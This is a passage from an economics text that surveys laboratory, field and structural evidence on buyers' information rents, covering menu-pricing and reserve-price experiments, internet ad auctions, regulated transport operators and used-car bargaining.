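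Bayrak and Bichler combine inspection with a worst-case design. If the seller knows only that values lie between 0 and 100 and average 50, a single posted price guarantees her at most about 8.6. With inspection, she can charge a buyer with value v (8/9)v − 11.1, which means she pays buyers with the lowest values. Because this payment is linear in v, it averages 33⅓ for every distribution with a mean of 50. A more complicated payment rule keeps the same guarantee and earns 37.2 if values turn out to be evenly spread, almost as much as the auction designed for that distribution.

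## Evidence from laboratories, auctions and regulated firms

Researchers can record the price a buyer pays, but his rent is hard to measure because only he knows his value. In a laboratory, they can solve this problem by assigning the values themselves.

### Sellers who choose menus

*Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2013) reports an experiment with 954 students at the University of Cologne. In the main treatments, each seller dealt once with a single anonymous buyer. She could offer good A, an inferior good B, or a choice between them, and neither good cost her anything. Half the buyers were high types, who valued A at 100 and B at 40. Low types valued B at 30. They valued A at 40 in the first version of the experiment and at 70 in the second.

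In the first version, the seller's best menu is A at 90 and B at 30. A high type gets a surplus of 10 from either good, and the seller earns 60 on average, compared with 50 from selling only A at 100. In the second version, her best option is to sell A to everyone at 70, which leaves high types a surplus of 30.

Most sellers made the right kind of offer. In the first version, 71 percent offered both goods, compared with 37 percent in the second. Of the 74 menus in the first version, 66 had prices at which profit-maximizing buyers would sort themselves by type. In practice, 81 percent of the high types bought A. Low types most often chose B, though 40 percent bought nothing.

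But the prices were much lower than predicted. The average menu charged 58 for A and 23 for B, and high types kept 39 on average, about four times the predicted rent. Private information can't account for all of this surplus, because buyers also kept some in a control treatment where the seller knew their type and should have left them nothing.

| Buyer | Predicted surplus, type known | Predicted surplus, type private | Actual surplus, type known | Actual surplus, type private |
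|---|---|---|---|---|
| High type, first version | 0 | 10 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| Low type, first version | 0 | 0 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| High type, second version | 0 | 30 | 28.4 | 42.9 |
| Low type, second version | 0 | 0 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of the information rent. For high types it is 9.8 in the first version, almost the predicted 10, but 14.6 in the second, about half the predicted 30. Low types did worse when their type was private. In the first version they mostly got the inferior good or nothing, and in the second, sellers who couldn't identify them charged them more.

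### What refusals do to the rent

Sellers left surplus even to buyers whose type they knew because buyers sometimes refuse a bad deal. In the control treatment for the first version, 13 percent of high types and 28 percent of low types bought nothing. People also sometimes refuse bad offers in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

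Hoppe and Schmitz model this with a buyer who dislikes getting less out of a purchase than the seller does. If the price p is more than his surplus v − p, he feels an extra loss of α times the difference. He then buys only if

p ≤ v(1 + α)/(1 + 2α).

Their estimates of α are close to 0.1 in all four treatments with human buyers. If every buyer had this α, the most each would pay would fall by a twelfth. Both prices in the best menu would fall by the same fraction, to 82.5 and 27.5. A high type would keep 17.5 in money instead of 10, and a low type would keep 2.5 instead of nothing. Concern for fairness therefore raises what buyers keep, but they would still keep part of the increase if the seller knew their types.

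An α of 0.1 is too small to explain average prices of 58 and 23. To measure how much of the gap from the optimal prices came from sellers' fear of refusals, Hoppe and Schmitz ran a treatment in which a computer played the buyer, and they told sellers that it would maximize its profit. In the first version, average prices rose to 79 for A and 31 for B. Of the 72 menus, 33 were within two units of the optimal prices, whereas only one seller facing a human buyer had come that close. The computer still kept an average surplus of 27 when it played a high type. With human buyers, high types' surplus had exceeded the prediction by 29 units. About 12 of those units disappeared when sellers no longer had to worry about refusals, so the other 17 must come from mistakes or from caution about the computer.

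Refusals also contradicted one prediction about welfare. In the second version, private information should have made no difference to total surplus, since the seller should always sell. But sales to high types created an average surplus of 93 when the seller didn't know the buyer's type and only 79 when she did. Of the 47 sellers who knew they faced a high type, 18 charged more than 70, and several of their buyers refused. Only 3 of the 46 sellers who faced a high type without knowing it charged that much.

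Each participant played only one round, and 100 units were worth €12. The results therefore describe beginners playing for small stakes, and a seller with more practice might learn how far she can raise her prices.

### Sellers who choose reserve prices

In *Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?*, Davis, Katok and Kwasnica (2011) gave sellers more practice by having each of 120 students set reserve prices in 60 second-price auctions for an object that was worthless to the seller. The bidders were computer programs that bid their values, so the sellers had no reason to worry about spite or fairness.

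Values ran from 0 to 100. For half the sellers most values were low, with F(v) = (v/100)^(1/3), and the best reserve was 42. For the others most values were high, with F(v) = (v/100)³, and the best reserve was 63. As we saw earlier, the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. But the sellers raised it when they faced more of them:

| Number of bidders | Average reserve, mostly low values (best: 42) | Average reserve, mostly high values (best: 63) |
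|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 61.9 |
| 7 | 38.7 | 67.8 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 73.9 |

These averages come from the 80 sellers who had to work out the consequences of a reserve price for themselves. The other 40 could type in any reserve and see the chance of a sale and the average revenue, yet their reserves rose even more steeply with the number of bidders. Overall, 73 percent of the sellers set significantly higher reserves when they had more bidders, and 10 percent set lower ones.

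The mistake is expensive only when there are few bidders. With one bidder whose values are mostly low, a seller who charges 19.2 earns 8.1 on average instead of 10.5, and the bidder's rent more than doubles, from 6.5 to 14.1. With ten such bidders, a reserve of 48.2 costs the seller about 0.25 percent of her revenue.

Risk aversion could explain why reserves were too low with one bidder, since a cautious seller accepts a lower price to make a sale more likely. But her best reserve wouldn't depend on the number of bidders, and it would never be above 42 or 63. Davis and colleagues find that a slightly better fit comes from a model in which a seller regrets both failing to sell and selling for less than the winner would have paid. With more bidders, a given reserve is less likely to leave the object unsold, so the regret of not selling matters less and she sets a higher reserve.

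Two replications closely reproduced the main finding. Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for "Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?"*, describe online repetitions of one treatment at two other universities, with 41 and 40 participants. Sellers raised the reserve by 3.2 and 2.8 for each extra bidder, compared with 3.3 in the original.

### Changing the reserve price in real auctions

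In a field experiment, a researcher changes the rules of a real sale for some items and compares their revenue with that of the rest. The researcher cannot see the bidders' values, but can measure how the change affects revenue.

Yahoo auctioned the advertising space next to its search results separately for each search term, but had used the same minimum price, or reserve, of 10 cents a click for all of them. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, adapted Myerson's theory to these auctions, estimated the best reserve for each search term, and raised the reserves for a treatment group accordingly. Revenue rose substantially. The gains were largest for frequently searched terms, terms with few bidders, and terms with a high estimated best reserve. We would expect the last two patterns, because raising a reserve matters most when competition is weak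 and the old minimum is far below the best one.

The experiment shows that the old reserves were too low, but it didn't try every alternative, so it doesn't show that the new ones were the best possible. It also doesn't measure the advertisers' rents. If an auction without a reserve gives the object to the bidder with the highest value, adding a reserve can only reduce welfare, so it must cut rents by at least as much as it raises revenue. In the earlier example with two bidders and values from 0 to 100, the best reserve raised revenue by 8⅓ but cut rents by 16⅔.

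Another field experiment covers display advertising, where a website auctions the chance to show an advertisement each time someone opens a page. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports that reserve prices raised a major publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with a reserve of zero. By comparison, when bidders' values are evenly spread from zero, the best reserve adds 25 percent with two bidders and only about 6 percent with three. The larger gain suggests that many of these auctions had few serious bidders, or a few bidders with much higher values than the rest.

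The same experiment found evidence that advertisers need to show their advertisement some minimum number of times. An advertiser who loses one auction because of a reserve price may therefore have to bid more in the next, so a reserve on one page can affect revenue on another. Myerson's model does not include this link between sales.

In an earlier and smaller experiment, *Field experiments on the effects of reserve prices in auctions*, the economist David Reiley sold collectible cards from the game Magic: The Gathering over the internet. He used sealed-bid auctions in which the winner paid his own bid, and varied the minimum bid. Higher minimums reduced the number of bidders and left more cards unsold, but the remaining cards sold for higher prices.

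Reiley also found that many bidders anticipated how the minimum would affect their rivals. Suppose two bidders have values evenly spread from 0 to 100. Without a minimum, a bidder with value 80 bids 40. A minimum of 30 still allows that bid, but it forces a rival with value 50, who would have bid 25, to bid at least 30. Because of this stiffer competition, the first bidder's best bid rises to about 45.6. Revenue equivalence depends on bidders making this kind of adjustment, so Reiley's evidence of it among hobbyist card traders is reassuring.

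In both the laboratory and Yahoo's auctions, reserves were too low when there were few bidders, which is when a low reserve leaves buyers the most rent. A seller with good records of past bids can avoid this mistake. Coey, Larsen and colleagues calculate reserve prices directly from such records, and apply the method to eBay. Suppose the two highest bids in three past second-price auctions were 90 and 20, 60 and 50, and 30 and 10. With no reserve, the seller would have collected 20 + 50 + 10 = 80. With a reserve of 60, she would have sold only the first two objects, for 60 each, and collected 120. No other reserve does better on these records. Three auctions are far too few to rely on, and Coey and colleagues work out how many a seller needs to get close to the maximum revenue. They also extend the method to calculate everything a seller needs to run Myerson's optimal auction.

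### Working backwards from bids to values

Economists usually measure rents outside the laboratory by assuming that people act in their own best interest and working out what value would make their observed choice the best one.

This is simple for a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays his bid. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins, and g(b) the rate at which that probability rises with the bid. A bidder with value v chooses b to maximize (v − b)G(b), so at his best bid

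v = b + G(b)/g(b).

A researcher can estimate the right-hand side from bid records. With two bidders and bids spread evenly from 0 to 50, G(b)/g(b) = b, so each bidder's value must be twice his bid. A bidder who bids 40 has value 80 and wins with probability 0.8, so his expected rent is 32, the same number we found earlier by starting from his value. Guerre and colleagues published this method in 2000, and Larsen and Zhang, whose study of car sales appears below, describe theirs as an extension of it.

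In procurement, the same method gives suppliers' costs, and the rent is the winning bid less the winner's cost. But bidders see things that the researcher doesn't. If one stretch of road is hard to repair and every contractor knows it, all of them bid high. A researcher who doesn't know about the road will mistake some of this common cost for private information and get the rent wrong. Elena Krasnokutskaya's 2011 study of highway contracts in Michigan found that much of the variation in costs came from features of this kind.

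Regulated firms pose another problem, because their costs depend on effort as well as on their private efficiency. Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi (2002) studied the operators of public transport in French cities. Some cities reimburse the operator's costs, while others pay a fixed amount and let it keep whatever it saves. Only fixed payments give the operator a reason to work at cutting costs, so comparing the two kinds of contract helps to separate efficiency from effort. In their model, reimbursing costs did worse than any of the best contracts for a regulator who doesn't know the operator's efficiency. Fixed payments did better, falling between those contracts and the best ones for a regulator who does know it.

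In a later study with David Martimort (2013), they estimated how much French cities lose because their contracts with operators can be renegotiated. They found that stronger commitment would raise welfare significantly, but that most of the gain would go to the operators. In our earlier examples of repeated sales, by contrast, commitment reduced the buyer's rent. The effect of commitment on rents evidently depends on which contracts the two sides can use.

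### Who gains from trade in used cars

Wholesale used-car auctions provide unusually detailed evidence on bargaining. A seller brings a car and tells the auctioneer a secret reserve price. Dealers then bid in an ascending auction. If the final bid is below the reserve, the seller and the highest bidder bargain by telephone through an employee of the auction house.

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, used about 265,000 records of this process, including every offer and the negotiations that failed. He estimated the dealers' values from the auction bids. He could only set limits on the sellers' values, from how they responded to the auction price. For instance, a seller who accepts $8,000 can't value the car at more than that.

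Some loss is unavoidable here, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed, but Larsen estimates it at only $9 to $59 per negotiation. The actual bargaining did much worse:

| Who sold the car | Shortfall from the best possible mechanism | Share of the possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers | $377 to $1,123 | 17 to 23% |
| Large institutions, such as banks and rental companies | $223 to $834 | 12 to 20% |

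About 35 percent of negotiations failed, and in over half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Private information may still have caused these failures, but Larsen finds that a different set of rules could have avoided most of them while giving both sides a reason to be honest about their values. Such rules might be too complicated for a telephone call, or might require an auction house to know the distribution of everyone's values. Dealers and sellers may also have settled into a particularly wasteful way of bargaining under the existing rules.

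Larsen's limits on sellers' values are too wide to show how the two sides divide the gains. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, get exact estimates by using the secret reserve price. A higher reserve makes the seller more likely to keep the car but lowers the amount she expects to receive. Suppose a slight increase would raise her chance of keeping the car by one percentage point and reduce her expected receipts by $90. If she is indifferent to this change, she must value the car at $9,000. Researchers can therefore infer her value from the reserve she chose, without knowing how the bargaining works.

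They apply this to 131,443 cars that large institutions offered at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. They measure a buyer's bargaining power by comparing his surplus with two extremes. At one extreme, the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer keeps only the information rent that Myerson's seller would leave him. At the other, the buyer makes the offer. Buyers' average surplus was 64 percent of the way from the first extreme to the second, and sellers' average surplus was 62 percent of the way along the equivalent scale for sellers.

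These numbers can add up to more than 100 percent because bargaining can produce more trade than a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the earlier example where both values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a buyer gets 0.042 on average if the seller makes the offer and 0.083 if the buyer makes it. In the best mechanism without a subsidy, each side gets 0.070, which is 69 percent of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer would put each side 50 percent of the way.

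So dealers buying these cars keep much more than the rent in Myerson's model, because the seller can't dictate the terms. But when a car manufacturer sells, it gets over 90 percent of the way to its best outcome, and the dealers get only 4 percent of the way to theirs. More dealers bid at these sales, which Larsen and Zhang think explains at least part of the difference. Their explanation fits Bulow and Klemperer's argument that competition is worth more to a seller than bargaining power.

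### When people don't behave as the theory assumes

These estimates of values, and therefore of rents, depend on the assumption that people choose what is best for them, which the data can partly test. In Larsen and Zhang's model, for instance, each further increase in a seller's chance of keeping her car must cost her at least as much as the one before, and every seller must do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. Larsen and Zhang impose both conditions on their estimates and find that the data do not conflict with them.

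But behavior can pass tests like these and still mislead, as happens when the method is applied to Davis and colleagues' experiment, where every seller valued the object at zero. According to the theory, a seller's own value equals the virtual value at the reserve price she chooses. When bidders' values were mostly low, sellers facing one bidder chose an average reserve of 19.2, where the virtual value is about −23. Sellers facing ten bidders chose 48.2, where it is about 8. A researcher who saw only the reserves would conclude that sellers with one bidder would pay to get rid of the object and that sellers with ten placed a positive value on keeping it.

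The same problem arises with prices. When sellers in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment knew that a buyer valued good A at 100, they charged him 69 on average. A researcher who assumed that informed sellers take the buyer's whole surplus would infer that the buyer valued the good at 69 and kept nothing, when he actually kept about 30.
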